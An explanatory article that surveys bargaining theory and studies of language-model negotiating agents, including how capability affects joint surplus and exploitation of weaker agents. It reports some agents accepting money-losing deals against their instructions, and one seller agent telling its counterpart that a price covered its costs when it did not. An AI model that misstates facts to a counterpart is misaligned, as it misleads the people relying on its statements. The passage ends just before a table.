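# How well language-model agents bargain as they become more capable

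## What a bargaining test measures

Bargaining is when two or more parties look for terms that all of them prefer to walking away. People have begun to hand some of their bargaining to language-model agents. These are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads messages, makes offers, and accepts or refuses the other side's offers on someone's behalf. Such agents negotiate prices, contracts and trades with people or with other agents.

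Researchers test these agents much as business schools test their students. They give each agent a role, some private facts about what its side needs, and a counterpart, then score the resulting deal. They want to know how the scores change as the underlying models become more capable. A more capable model might find deals that benefit both sides and that a weaker model would miss. It might also get more for its own side at the other's expense. Both can happen in the same negotiation, and a single score seldom separates them, so it helps to start with a case simple enough to work out by hand.

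### One sale, one price

Suppose a woman selling a bicycle will take no less than $60 for it, and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These are their reservation prices, and neither knows the other's. A reservation price usually comes from an outside option, which is what a party gets if the talks fail. If a shop sells an equally good bicycle for $100, the buyer has no reason to pay the woman more than that. If the shop then cuts its price to $90, his reservation price drops to $90 too. Negotiation courses call the outside option a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

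Any price between the seller's minimum of $60 and the buyer's maximum of $100 leaves both better off than no deal. This interval is the bargaining range, also called the ZOPA ("zone of possible agreement"). At $80, the seller gains $20 over her minimum and the buyer saves $20 on his maximum. At $92, she gains $32 and he gains $8. The total is $40 in both cases. The joint surplus is the total gain of all parties over their outside options, and it is the same at every price within the range. The price determines each party's surplus share. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write the buyer's share as (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's as (p − s)/(b − s), where b and s are the buyer's and seller's reservation prices and p is the agreed price. At $92, the seller's share is 32/40, or 80%.

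A buyer who agrees to pay $110 has made a losing deal, one that leaves him worse off than no deal. Economists call accepting it individually irrational. His loss of $10 and the seller's gain of $50 still add up to a gain of $40, so the mistake affects only how that gain is divided. If the seller's minimum is instead $100 and the buyer's maximum is $60, no price suits both. Any sale would move the bicycle from someone who values it at $100 to someone who values it at $60, a joint loss of $40, so the right result is no deal. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately included such cases in their test. Of the 600 items that each pairing of models haggled over, 200 had no bargaining range. A high deal rate, meaning the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, is therefore a good sign only where a range exists, and researchers usually count it only for those cases.

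A more capable agent thus has few ways to enlarge the total in a game about a single price. It can close more of the sales that are worth closing and refuse losing deals when no price suits both sides. If delay shrinks the surplus, it can also settle sooner. For example, if each extra round reduces the surplus by 5%, $40 in the first round falls to about $32.60 by the fifth. Any other skill, such as opening with a bold offer or guessing the other side's limit, only changes how the parties split the surplus, unless it also changes whether or when they agree.

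### Two issues and a trade

Once the contract has a second term, the total is no longer fixed. For example, a workshop and its parts supplier might have settled the price but still need to agree on the delivery date and the payment date. Getting its preferred delivery date is worth 60 to the workshop, and getting its own is worth 20 to the supplier. For the payment date, the values are 20 to the workshop and 60 to the supplier. In this example, a compromise gives each side a proportional part of these amounts.

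| Agreement | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Buyer decides delivery, supplier decides payment | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Buyer decides delivery, halfway on payment | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Buyer decides both | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Suppose two sides would each get 40 by splitting every issue evenly, but 60 if each gave up the issue it cares about less. The even split then wastes a third of the available gain. Increasing the joint surplus through such a trade is called value creation, while increasing one's own share of it is called value claiming. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that nobody can change to help one party without hurting the other. The trade is on the frontier, but the even split is not, because trading makes both sides better off. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides a deal's joint surplus by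 the largest one the case allows, which would give the even split a score of 0.67.

The lower rows of the table show that claiming value can reduce the total. If a buyer who already has the delivery date also wins half of the payment issue, the buyer gains 10 and the supplier loses 30, so the total falls from 120 to 100. If the price were still open, the buyer could leave the trade as it is and ask for a discount, and the total would stay at 120.

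Parties to a negotiation can agree on some issues and conflict on others. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two friends sharing a pizza. The number of slices each gets is a distributive issue, since one friend's gain is the other's loss. If both like cheese, the amount of cheese is a compatible issue, and they need only discover that they agree. If one is hungrier and the other cares more about a thick crust, they can trade slices for crust, which makes the game integrative. To find such a trade, at least one friend has to reveal what matters to them, and the other can also use this to demand more. Creating value and claiming it therefore depend on the same information, which is one reason an agent good at one may not be good at the other.

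### What theory predicts

Long before language models, economists worked out how ideal bargainers would handle cases like these. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two highly rational people should expect from a bargain if each knows the other's preferences and neither is the better negotiator. He set four conditions for a reasonable answer. The parties should not settle for a deal when another would be better for both. If the situation is symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the deal, and neither should changing the units in which each side measures its gains. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes u₁ × u₂, the product of the two parties' gains over no agreement.

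For the bicycle, this means maximizing (p − 60)(100 − p). The product peaks at a price of $80, where it is 20 × 20 = 400; at $92 it is 32 × 8 = 256. In the parts contract, the full trade gives 60 × 60 = 3,600, compared with 1,600 for the halfway deal, so the rule favors efficiency as well as balance. Nash showed that both sides make the same profit when money can change hands freely. In his example of barter without money, two men swap a few possessions and gain 12 and 5 under the solution, but these units measure each man's own satisfaction and can't be compared between them. Researchers often use the Nash bargaining solution as a baseline for a fair split. It is much less useful for predicting what unequal agents will agree to, because Nash assumed equal bargaining skill.

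Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, put a procedure in place of the fairness conditions. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, and delay hurts them both. Say that after each round of delay a share of the pie keeps a fraction d₁ of its worth to the player who proposes first, and d₂ to the other. With rational play, the first proposer gets

(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

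If the bicycle's seller makes the first offer and both people have a d of 0.95, she gets 51% of the surplus. If the buyer is in a hurry and his d is 0.8, her share rises to 83%, which means a price of about $93. If each round has a fixed cost instead of a percentage cost, a first proposer whose cost is lower than the other player's gets the whole surplus. Bargaining power in this model comes from patience, with a small advantage for going first. Patience is an odd quantity to ascribe to a language model, which loses almost nothing by bargaining for another round. Bergemann and colleagues limit their agents to ten rounds but impose no penalty for delay, so an agent gains nothing by conceding early, except perhaps a lower risk of running out of rounds.

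Neither result accounts for the seller and the buyer not knowing each other's limits. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a sale in which only the seller knows what the item is worth to her, only the buyer knows what it is worth to him, and the ranges of possible values overlap. They proved that no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile sale and no others if both sides take part voluntarily, pursue their own gain and receive no outside subsidy. The seller gains by claiming the item is worth a little more to her than it is, and the buyer by claiming it is worth a little less to him, and sometimes the two exaggerations together prevent a sale that both would have liked.

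They also computed the size of the problem for a simple case, which in dollars has each person's value equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. The best possible procedure then completes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. It captures 56% of the worthwhile sales but 84% of the available gains, because the sales that fail are those with small gains. One procedure that does this well has both people secretly write down a price and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. A seller whose true minimum is $60 would write $65 and a buyer whose true maximum is $100 would write $75, so they would trade at $70. If the buyer's maximum were $80, he would write about $61.67, so the sale would fail and a $20 surplus would be lost.

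A deal rate below 100% is therefore not in itself a sign of incompetence, and greater cunning on both sides will not remove the loss. Candor might, because two agents that stated their true limits would complete every worthwhile sale, but an agent that did so alone would give its counterpart the information needed to take the surplus. The theorem also assumes that values can fall anywhere in a range. If instead the seller's minimum is always either $1 or $4 and the buyer's maximum either $0 or $3, a posted price of $2 allows every worthwhile sale.

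### Pairing strong and weak agents

The table below uses invented deal rates and prices to show the effect of unequal skill in the earlier bicycle example, where the limits are $60 and $100. Gains are averages over all negotiations, counting a failed one as zero.

| Pairing (invented numbers) | Deal rate | Price | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
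| Weak seller, weak buyer | 80% | $80 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $32 |
| Strong seller, weak buyer | 90% | $92 | $28.80 | $7.20 | $36 |
| Weak seller, strong buyer | 90% | $68 | $7.20 | $28.80 | $36 |
| Strong seller, strong buyer | 95% | $80 | $19.00 | $19.00 | $38 |

When only the seller upgrades, the joint surplus rises by $4 and the buyer's expected gain falls by more than half. When both upgrade, each gains $3. So better agents can make bargaining more efficient even if a person with a weak agent loses when the other side gets a strong one. Whether the weaker side loses depends on the price and the deal rate. At a deal rate of 90%, the buyer in this example breaks even at a price of about $82.22. Below that price, the extra deals make up for the worse terms, and the seller's upgrade helps both sides.

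The payoffs in the table also create an arms race. A buyer does better with the strong agent whether the seller's agent is weak ($28.80 instead of $16) or strong ($19 instead of $7.20), and the same holds for the seller. But if the strong agent costs $5 more per negotiation and both sides buy it, each ends up with $14, less than the $16 each got when both agents were weak. A side that switched back alone would get only $7.20.

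Researchers measured such effects well before the current models. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks on 5,808 human dialogues about dividing up books, hats and balls together worth 10 points to each side. An agent that had practiced for points and planned ahead played against a fixed network that imitated people, raising the combined score from 10.9 to 12.5 and cutting the imitator's score from 5.5 to 4.2. With human partners, it reached agreement in 57% of dialogues, compared with 77% for the imitator. Davidson and colleagues (2024) tested large language models and found that GPT-4 agreed in 28% of games against itself, while Claude 2 agreed in 61%; some strong models also lost to weaker ones. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, used their NegotiationArena platform to run a sale with a seller's limit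 of 40 and a buyer's limit of 60. GPT-4 as buyer paid 41 on average, capturing 95% of the surplus, though the four models they tested did about equally well as sellers.

Such results depend a good deal on which average is used. A bicycle seller who holds out for $96 and closes 40% of her sales gains $36 per deal but averages $14.40 per negotiation, which is less than the weak seller's $16. Davidson and colleagues therefore report averages for both all games and completed games. In a summary of that work, EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team was based, notes that a very agreeable model can score well across all games, while a tough one may do better across completed games. Counting wins can be even more misleading. Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to be cunning and to insult its opponent in a game about splitting $100. As the second player, it had almost never won without this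 instruction. With it, GPT-4 won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average take stayed at about $49 because more negotiations ended without a deal.

### Opponents and measures of strength

In self-play, which Zhu and colleagues call mirror-play, two copies of the same model negotiate with each other, as in the top and bottom rows of the bicycle table. Averaged over both roles, a model's share against itself is always one half, so in a one-price game self-play can measure how often deals close but not who takes advantage of whom. Someone who ran only self-play on the invented agents would see the joint surplus rise from $32 to $38 but would miss the buyer left with $7.20. Davidson and colleagues point out that self-play can overrate a model whose willingness to cooperate would be exploited by others, and underrate one that does badly against itself but would beat weaker opponents.

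Cross-play, in which two different models negotiate, fills in the middle rows. A model's score depends on which other models are in the pool, and in a full tournament the shares average one half however good the models become. Results can also depend on roles and turn order. In a NegotiationArena game about exchanging resources, GPT-4 won 76% of the decided games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 moved second, but Claude 2.1 won 72% when the order was reversed. A researcher who tried only one order would have mistaken what was mostly an advantage in moving second for a difference between the models. Bergemann and colleagues address part of this problem by having each of five models play both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same items.

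A scripted opponent is a program that makes and accepts offers by fixed rules, so every model faces the same counterpart. The researcher knows the rules and can work out how well an ideal player would have done. But a script does not get annoyed or change its approach in ways its designer left out. This mattered in the 2017 experiment, where the agents that Lewis and colleagues trained or equipped to score points tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. That worked better on the fixed imitator than on people, who often preferred to walk away with zero points.

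Researchers also have to decide what counts as a stronger agent. Some use a public rating, such as a position on a general leaderboard, which puts models from different companies on one scale. Highly rated models also tend to differ in age and training, so a link between rating and bargaining results doesn't show that general ability caused the results. Others compare a company's cheaper model with its more expensive one. For example, Bergemann and colleagues tested both Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are priced at $0.30 and $1.25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. This kind of comparison keeps the maker and generation the same, but a company offers only a few tiers. Researchers can also keep the model fixed and vary how much it reasons before each reply. That comes closest to a controlled experiment, though it doesn't measure the effect of better training.

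Written instructions alone can change a model's payoff, which complicates all of these comparisons. In NegotiationArena, telling a model to act desperate raised its payoff against standard GPT-4 by 20%. Bergemann and colleagues give all their models the same instructions, including expert advice on opening offers and concessions, so the scores reflect how well each model bargains with that advice.

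Different ways of improving an agent may also affect its opponent's score differently. Lewis and colleagues tested planning and practice separately. When an imitating network planned by simulating possible continuations of the conversation before it spoke, its score against a plain imitator rose from 5.4 to 7.3, and the plain imitator still scored 5.1. An agent that had practiced for points but did not plan scored a similar 7.1, but the plain imitator scored only 4.2 against it.

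## Thirty models in three negotiation games

The early experiments each compared too few models to show a trend. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 games with more than 30 models. They found that a more capable agent both enlarges the joint surplus and takes an unfair share from a weaker counterpart.

In machine learning, a scaling law is a regular relation between a model's size or training and its performance. Zhang and colleagues looked for similar regularities in bargaining by varying how capable the agents were, how many took part and how much their interests conflicted. They measured capability by LMArena Elo, a public rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and by how much reasoning they allowed the agents. Joie Zhang, the first author, covered the same three games in a Princeton senior thesis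 of the same title, dated April 2026. The abstracts of the two works give the direction of each effect but no slopes, margins of error, detailed payoffs or model names, so the worked examples below use invented numbers.

### The games and the degree of competition

In item allocation, agents divide objects that they may value differently, like the books, hats and balls in the 2017 experiment. In treaty bargaining, which the thesis calls diplomatic accord negotiation, they settle the terms of an agreement. In participatory budgeting, named after the practice of letting residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget, they must agree on shared projects and who pays for them.

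Giving the agents similar preferences makes item allocation more competitive. Suppose two agents divide a lamp and a rug. If one values them at 80 and 20 and the other at 20 and 80, each can take its favorite, for a combined payoff of 160. If both value the lamp at 80 and the rug at 20, the combined payoff is 100 however they divide them. The thesis reports that more competition lowered the combined payoff in all three games. Part of that drop may have occurred because even perfect bargainers would have had less to share. To tell whether the agents also bargained worse, one would have to compare each combined payoff with the highest one possible in that game.

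### Measuring exploitation

The thesis uses an exploitation index to tell whether a stronger agent gained at its counterpart's expense. The index compares the agents' payoffs with those of a fair deal. For item allocation and treaties, the fair deal is the Nash bargaining solution. In the earlier parts contract, that solution gave the workshop and the supplier 60 each. An agent that raises the workshop's payoff from 40 to 60 by finding the trade has not exploited the supplier. If it also wins half of the supplier's favorite issue, it gets 70, 10 above the fair baseline, and leaves the supplier with 30.

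Participatory budgeting uses a different baseline, Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays for a project in proportion to how much they benefit from it. If a shared well costs $6,000 and is worth $9,000 to a farmer and $3,000 to a gardener, the farmer pays three quarters of the cost.

| How they share the cost | Farmer pays | Gardener pays | Farmer's gain | Gardener's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
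| Equal payments | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Lindahl cost sharing | $4,500 | $1,500 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| Nash bargaining solution | $6,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

If the two pay equally, the farmer gains $1,500 more than the Lindahl share but $3,000 more than the Nash share. The same deal would look twice as exploitative with the Nash baseline, so it is risky to compare the size of the index between the budgeting game and the other two.

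Lindahl's rule is also hard to apply outside an experiment, because it rewards people for understating how much something is worth to them. If the gardener claimed that the well was worth only $1,000, the gardener would pay $600 instead of $1,500. Researchers avoid this problem when they assign the values themselves, because they can work out the fair payments whatever the agents say.

### Larger totals and less equal shares

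Joint efficiency rose with capability, and so did the amount that stronger agents extracted from weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that helps someone and hurts nobody. The weaker party's expected gain can fall even when the total rises, as the bicycle buyer's did when only the seller upgraded.

The paper places the crossover from fair to exploitative play "within the current frontier", meaning among the leading models of the time. The abstract gives no rating for this point and leaves open whether the crossover depends on the stronger agent's own rating or on the gap between the two agents. The practical advice would differ between these cases. If the gap matters, people can protect themselves by getting an agent about as good as the other side's. If the absolute rating matters, two very strong agents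 might each press for more than a fair share and fail to agree.

According to another version of the paper's abstract, capability scaling also became non-monotone at high competition, so a higher rating did not always go with a better result when interests clashed sharply. One possible reason is that highly competitive games offer few trades to discover, so a model that is good at spotting them would lose its advantage.

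Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining absorbed differences in capability more stably than the other two games. This may be because treaty terms often allow compromise. Two countries that disagree about a fishing quota can settle on a number in between, but an item such as a lamp has to go to one agent or the other, so a weak agent can lose more from a single mistake. The thesis, however, found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and in diplomatic accords. Both findings could be true if "stably" refers to the total gains or how often agents agreed, rather than how they divided the gains. The results might also have changed between the two versions. Either way, the reported stability is weak evidence that a treaty format protects the weaker side.

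The thesis found that agents in the participatory budgeting game had more trouble coordinating when resources were scarce. For example, if the farmer and the gardener have $4,000 each and back different $6,000 projects, neither project gets built. Signs of exploitation were weaker in this game, possibly because a stronger agent can't take an unfair share of a project that never gets built.

The team also ran games with up to ten agents. The thesis calls its results for more than two agents preliminary, but they suggest that a capable agent can keep its advantage in a group, and sometimes increase it, through focal points and coalitions. A focal point is an option people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. Ten agents form 45 pairs, too many for every pair to bargain separately, so the first clear proposal may become the focal point, which lets the agent that wrote it set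 the terms. A coalition is a group that agrees among itself and leaves others out. Two-agent games can have focal points but not coalitions, so two-agent tests may understate what a strong model can gain in a larger negotiation.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and developers can limit its length. Zhang and colleagues varied this limit and found that raising it did not reliably improve bargaining. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had reached a much more favorable conclusion about reasoning in *The Price of Thought* (October 2025). They had copies of the same model play three games with each other in English, German and Italian, and compared the results with reasoning on and off.

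In the version of Deal or No Deal used here, players discuss a set of items for up to five messages each and then make secret proposals. If the proposals conflict, both players get zero. In Air Balloon Survival, two players in a sinking balloon must agree on which of 15 or 35 items to keep without exceeding a weight limit. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of letters, and the two must move the letters until the grids match. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games that players finished within the rules multiplied by the quality of the outcome.

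| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

These are averages over the three games and languages. GPT-5 cost almost four times as much to run with reasoning on, and its gain varied from 24.6 points in Italian to 37.0 in German. Llama did worse with reasoning on, but that version was a separate model that its developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the difference could come from that training. Longer reasoning was not necessarily better. In a sample of transcripts, Llama and Nemotron often repeated the same thought three or more times and scored poorly, while Qwen-3 did so in 60% of its reasoning traces and still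 scored well.

The models with published weights nearly always reasoned in English, even when negotiating in German or Italian, while Claude 4 mostly reasoned in the language of the game. With reasoning on, Nemotron failed every German game of Deal or No Deal, apparently because it kept writing its final proposals in English.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hakimov and colleagues did not measure which player did better. In self-play, both players get the same extra reasoning, and in Clean Up their interests don't conflict. Air Balloon Survival rewards balanced outcomes by taking the harmonic mean of the two players' results. If one gets 90% of what it could have had and the other 30%, the pair scores 45%, not the ordinary average of 60%. When players of Deal or No Deal are told to maximize their own points, the score depends only on whether one player could have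 had more without the other getting less. In the example that Hakimov and colleagues print, one player values the balls most and the other the book, and a good trade yields 16 points in total. A deal that gave everything to the player who values the book most would yield 10 points for that player and 0 for the other, but it would still earn a perfect quality score because that player puts some value on every item.

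Reasoning also seems to have helped most where a model had a particular weakness, and less where it could already handle the arithmetic and the rules. With reasoning, Claude 4's score rose from 90.1 to 94.4 in English Deal or No Deal and from 26.2 to 83.8 in Air Balloon Survival. Air Balloon Survival requires choosing the best combination of 35 items under a weight limit, which is a hard calculation even without bargaining.

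Models might also spend more thought on working out the other side's preferences, which they already do well. In the experiments in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents often identified these preferences early and accurately but then failed to use them. They tended to accommodate the latest offer or stay close to the opening one instead of making each concession conditional on getting something back. A template for stating trades made the proposed exchanges clearer but no more effective. If the difficulty is carrying out a plan over several turns, thinking longer before each message may not fix it.

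### Is a chat rating a good measure?

The main result of Zhang and colleagues depends on LMArena Elo, so it matters what that rating measures. A visitor to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then finds the scores that best fit all the votes together. On the usual Elo scale, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

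1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. Ordinary Elo, which chess players use, updates after every contest. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) notes that this makes it noisy for ranking models, because the result depends heavily on the order of the contests.

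One advantage of the rating is that it doesn't come from bargaining games. But voters choose the answer they like better, and a likable answer may be a poor bargaining move. A model that agrees quickly could please voters but overpay a seller. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, also object that nobody can control what people ask or rerun the test. They prefer dialogue games, which a program scores by fixed rules, and had nine models play 14 of them, including the three from the 2025 study.

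Some other measures of general strength do correlate with better bargaining. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) compared buying and selling results with scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Models with higher scores, such as GPT-4o, generally won more often and got better prices, though the match was imperfect. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, got larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. However, size is a poor guide when comparing models from different companies. In the 2026 dialogue games, Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, averaged 40.5 points, less than the much smaller Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6.

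A single rating cannot describe how well a model bargains, because the result also depends on the opponent's style. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that leading models developed different ways of bargaining as they improved, rather than converging on one. Some consistently took advantage of weaker models. Two models with the same chat rating could therefore treat the same opponent quite differently.

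Zhu and colleagues fit a rating to negotiation payoffs instead of using the chat rating. Their rating is better for choosing a negotiating agent, but it can't answer Zhang and colleagues' question. Models with higher payoffs would get higher ratings whether or not general ability was related to payoffs.

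## Nine models negotiating supply contracts

Zhang and colleagues found that a stronger agent increases the total surplus and also takes an unfair share of it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agree that stronger agents increase the total, but they conclude that a model's maker predicts who gets the surplus better than the model's strength does. Their data support the finding about total surplus as long as the penalty for delay is small. Their conclusion about who gets the surplus is less secure, because most of their negotiations were self-play and the ones between different makers' models used only flagship models.

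The paper, whose current version dates from July 2026, covers 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Liang and Xu used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), and sorted them into flagship, middle and baseline tiers.

### One contract, worked through

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and any units the buyer fails to resell are worthless. Demand is either high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The buyer knows which it is, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers, each with a short message, for up to ten rounds. If they never agree, both get nothing.

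Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60, so an extra unit is worth ordering if it has at least an even chance of selling. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units. The buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them for $4,561, which leaves a joint surplus of $2,161 after $2,400 in production costs. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is $961. The joint surplus depends on the quantity ordered, and the payment only divides it between buyer and seller. For example, a payment of $3,537 for the 80 units would give the seller $1,137 and the buyer $1,023.

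Rubinstein's formula gives the same payment if the seller makes the first offer and each round of delay multiplies both sides' profits by 0.9. Liang and Xu call this multiplier patience, and they told each agent both sides' patience. In some negotiations they lowered the buyer's patience to 0.7 or 0.4, and in others they lowered the seller's to 0.4.

A buyer with high demand may want to hide it. If the buyer makes the first offer and both sides have a patience of 0.9, it keeps $1,137 by honestly ordering 80 units, but only $745 by posing as a low-demand buyer and ordering 40. With a patience of 0.4, the buyer's position is so weak that it keeps $338 by being honest and $389 by posing. A buyer whose demand really is low then has to prove it. It can do so by ordering about 38 units instead of 40, for $1,959, because a high-demand buyer would gain nothing by copying that order. The smaller order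 costs the low-demand buyer less than $4 of profit.

Economists call a solution like this a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. At every point in the talks, each side's plan must be its best response to the other's, given its beliefs, and each side must update those beliefs consistently as offers come in. Feng, Lai and Lu (2015), in *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information*, derived the equilibrium for talks the seller opens, and Liang and Xu derived one for talks the buyer opens. If the buyer opens, the two sides agree in the first round. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

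This gives a fixed standard for speed, joint surplus and how the surplus is divided. But it describes ideal play against an ideal opponent, so a model can earn more by departing from it when its opponent isn't ideal. When flagship models from different developers negotiated with each other, Gemini-3-Pro departed furthest from this standard as a buyer and also did best overall.

### How much surplus the models found

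In the main experiment, each model negotiated 240 times with a copy of itself. The surplus column ignores the cost of delay.

| Model | Tier | Rounds | Share of best possible surplus | Losing deals | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Flagship | 2.68 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 37.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Flagship | 3.31 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | Flagship | 3.75 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
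| GPT-5-mini | Middle | 2.43 | 94.0% | 0.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Middle | 3.11 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Middle | 3.26 | 96.1% | 1.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 3.40 | 84.6% | 36.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Baseline | 2.45 | 98.7% | 2.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Baseline | 2.48 | 89.8% | 20.0% | 52.7% |

The flagships captured 98.9% of the best possible surplus on average, the middle tier 96.4% and the baseline tier 91.0%. Nearly all negotiations ended in agreement, as expected, because every case had a bargaining range and nobody had an outside option worth more than zero. Most of the missing surplus came from orders of the wrong size. High-demand buyers, for example, ended up with 74 units on average instead of 80. Failed negotiations accounted for about a quarter of the loss.

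The tiers overlap more than their averages suggest. Google's baseline model did slightly better than OpenAI's flagship and as well as Alibaba's flagship. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B pull the baseline average down. They are the oldest of the nine and the only two that Liang and Xu class as non-reasoning models, so the tier comparison mixes general strength with age and reasoning. A side experiment with the Qwen3 family gives a cleaner comparison because its models share a design. The 14-billion-parameter version captured 94.1% of the surplus, the 32-billion version 96.1% and Qwen3-Max 98.7%. Stronger models seem to find more surplus, but competent models already capture most of it.

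The models differ more in how often they make losing deals. Agents had instructions never to accept a contract with negative profit. The flagships made no such deals in self-play and only three in 1,440 negotiations between different makers' flagships, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. In self-play at the lower tiers, one side lost money in 0.6% of middle-tier deals and 19.2% of baseline deals. In one case, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned privately that this left it a small margin. Even if it had sold all 40 units at $60 each, it would only have broken even, and its expected loss was $239. In another, a seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

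The first of these contracts has the right quantity, so, as with the overpriced bicycle, the mistake affects only how the surplus is divided. Losing deals therefore have little effect on the total surplus. They made up almost a fifth of the baseline tier's agreements but lowered its share of the possible surplus by only 1.7 percentage points. A short program that calculates the expected profit before an agent accepts could catch most of them if the firm has a decent demand forecast. Liang and Xu consider such a check essential for baseline models and would monitor the higher tiers more lightly.

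### The cost of delay

The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice the equilibrium number. The flagships were the slowest, at 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the baseline tier. A deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first if both sides have a patience of 0.9, but only 16% to a buyer with a patience of 0.4. The agents lost between 21 and 34 percentage points of the best possible surplus to delay, depending on the patience settings.

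Once the delay penalty is included, the flagships lose their lead. They kept 65.3% of the surplus, compared with 68.0% for the middle tier and 65.4% for the baseline tier. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model, kept the most, at 79.3%, while Qwen3-Max kept only 50.8%. This counts against the claim that capability creates value, because each agent was instructed to maximize its profit after the penalty. Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds. That seems fair for routine purchasing. But if a manager has to approve each counteroffer, a round could easily take a day, and a fast baseline model might serve a firm better than a slow flagship.

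Some of the delay came from poor opening offers. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, about midway between the best quantities for high and low demand. Sixty units yield only 83% of the possible surplus if demand is high and 62% if it is low, so the two sides then had to find a better quantity. Buyers that made the first offer usually revealed their demand through the quantity they requested, which averaged 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. The two sides then bargained mostly over price. People also take longer to bargain when one side has private information. Davis and Hyndman (2021), in *Private Information and Dynamic Bargaining in Supply Chains*, studied a related game in which only the supplier knew its cost, and found that talks took longer but did not end in disagreement more often.

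When GPT-5.2's reasoning effort went from low to high, its negotiations shortened from an average of 2.95 rounds to 2.53, and the surplus left after delay rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The total surplus before delay and its division between buyer and seller did not change significantly. Both sides got the extra reasoning, though, as in the games of Hakimov and colleagues.

### Who got the surplus

In self-play, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Qwen's. These figures show which role a model plays better, not which model would win against another. They also vary within a family. Qwen's three models range from 53% to 91%, a wider gap than between the Qwen and OpenAI averages.

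Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. Each model was the buyer in half of the negotiations. The results resemble the invented bicycle example. The profits below are averages over both roles, before any penalty for delay.

| Pairing | GPT-5.2's profit | GPT-5-mini's profit | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with itself | – | $716 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini | $878 | $621 | $1,499 |
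| GPT-5.2 with itself | $767 | – | $1,534 |

When one side upgrades from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, the total rises by $67 and the other side loses $95. Within this family, the stronger model both increases the total and takes more of it, much as Zhang and colleagues found. GPT-5.2's advantage as a seller came partly from holding out longer, for 2.46 rounds compared with 2.03 when GPT-5-mini sold to it.

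Between makers the pattern is less simple. The next table gives the buyer's share for each combination of the three flagships, including self-play.

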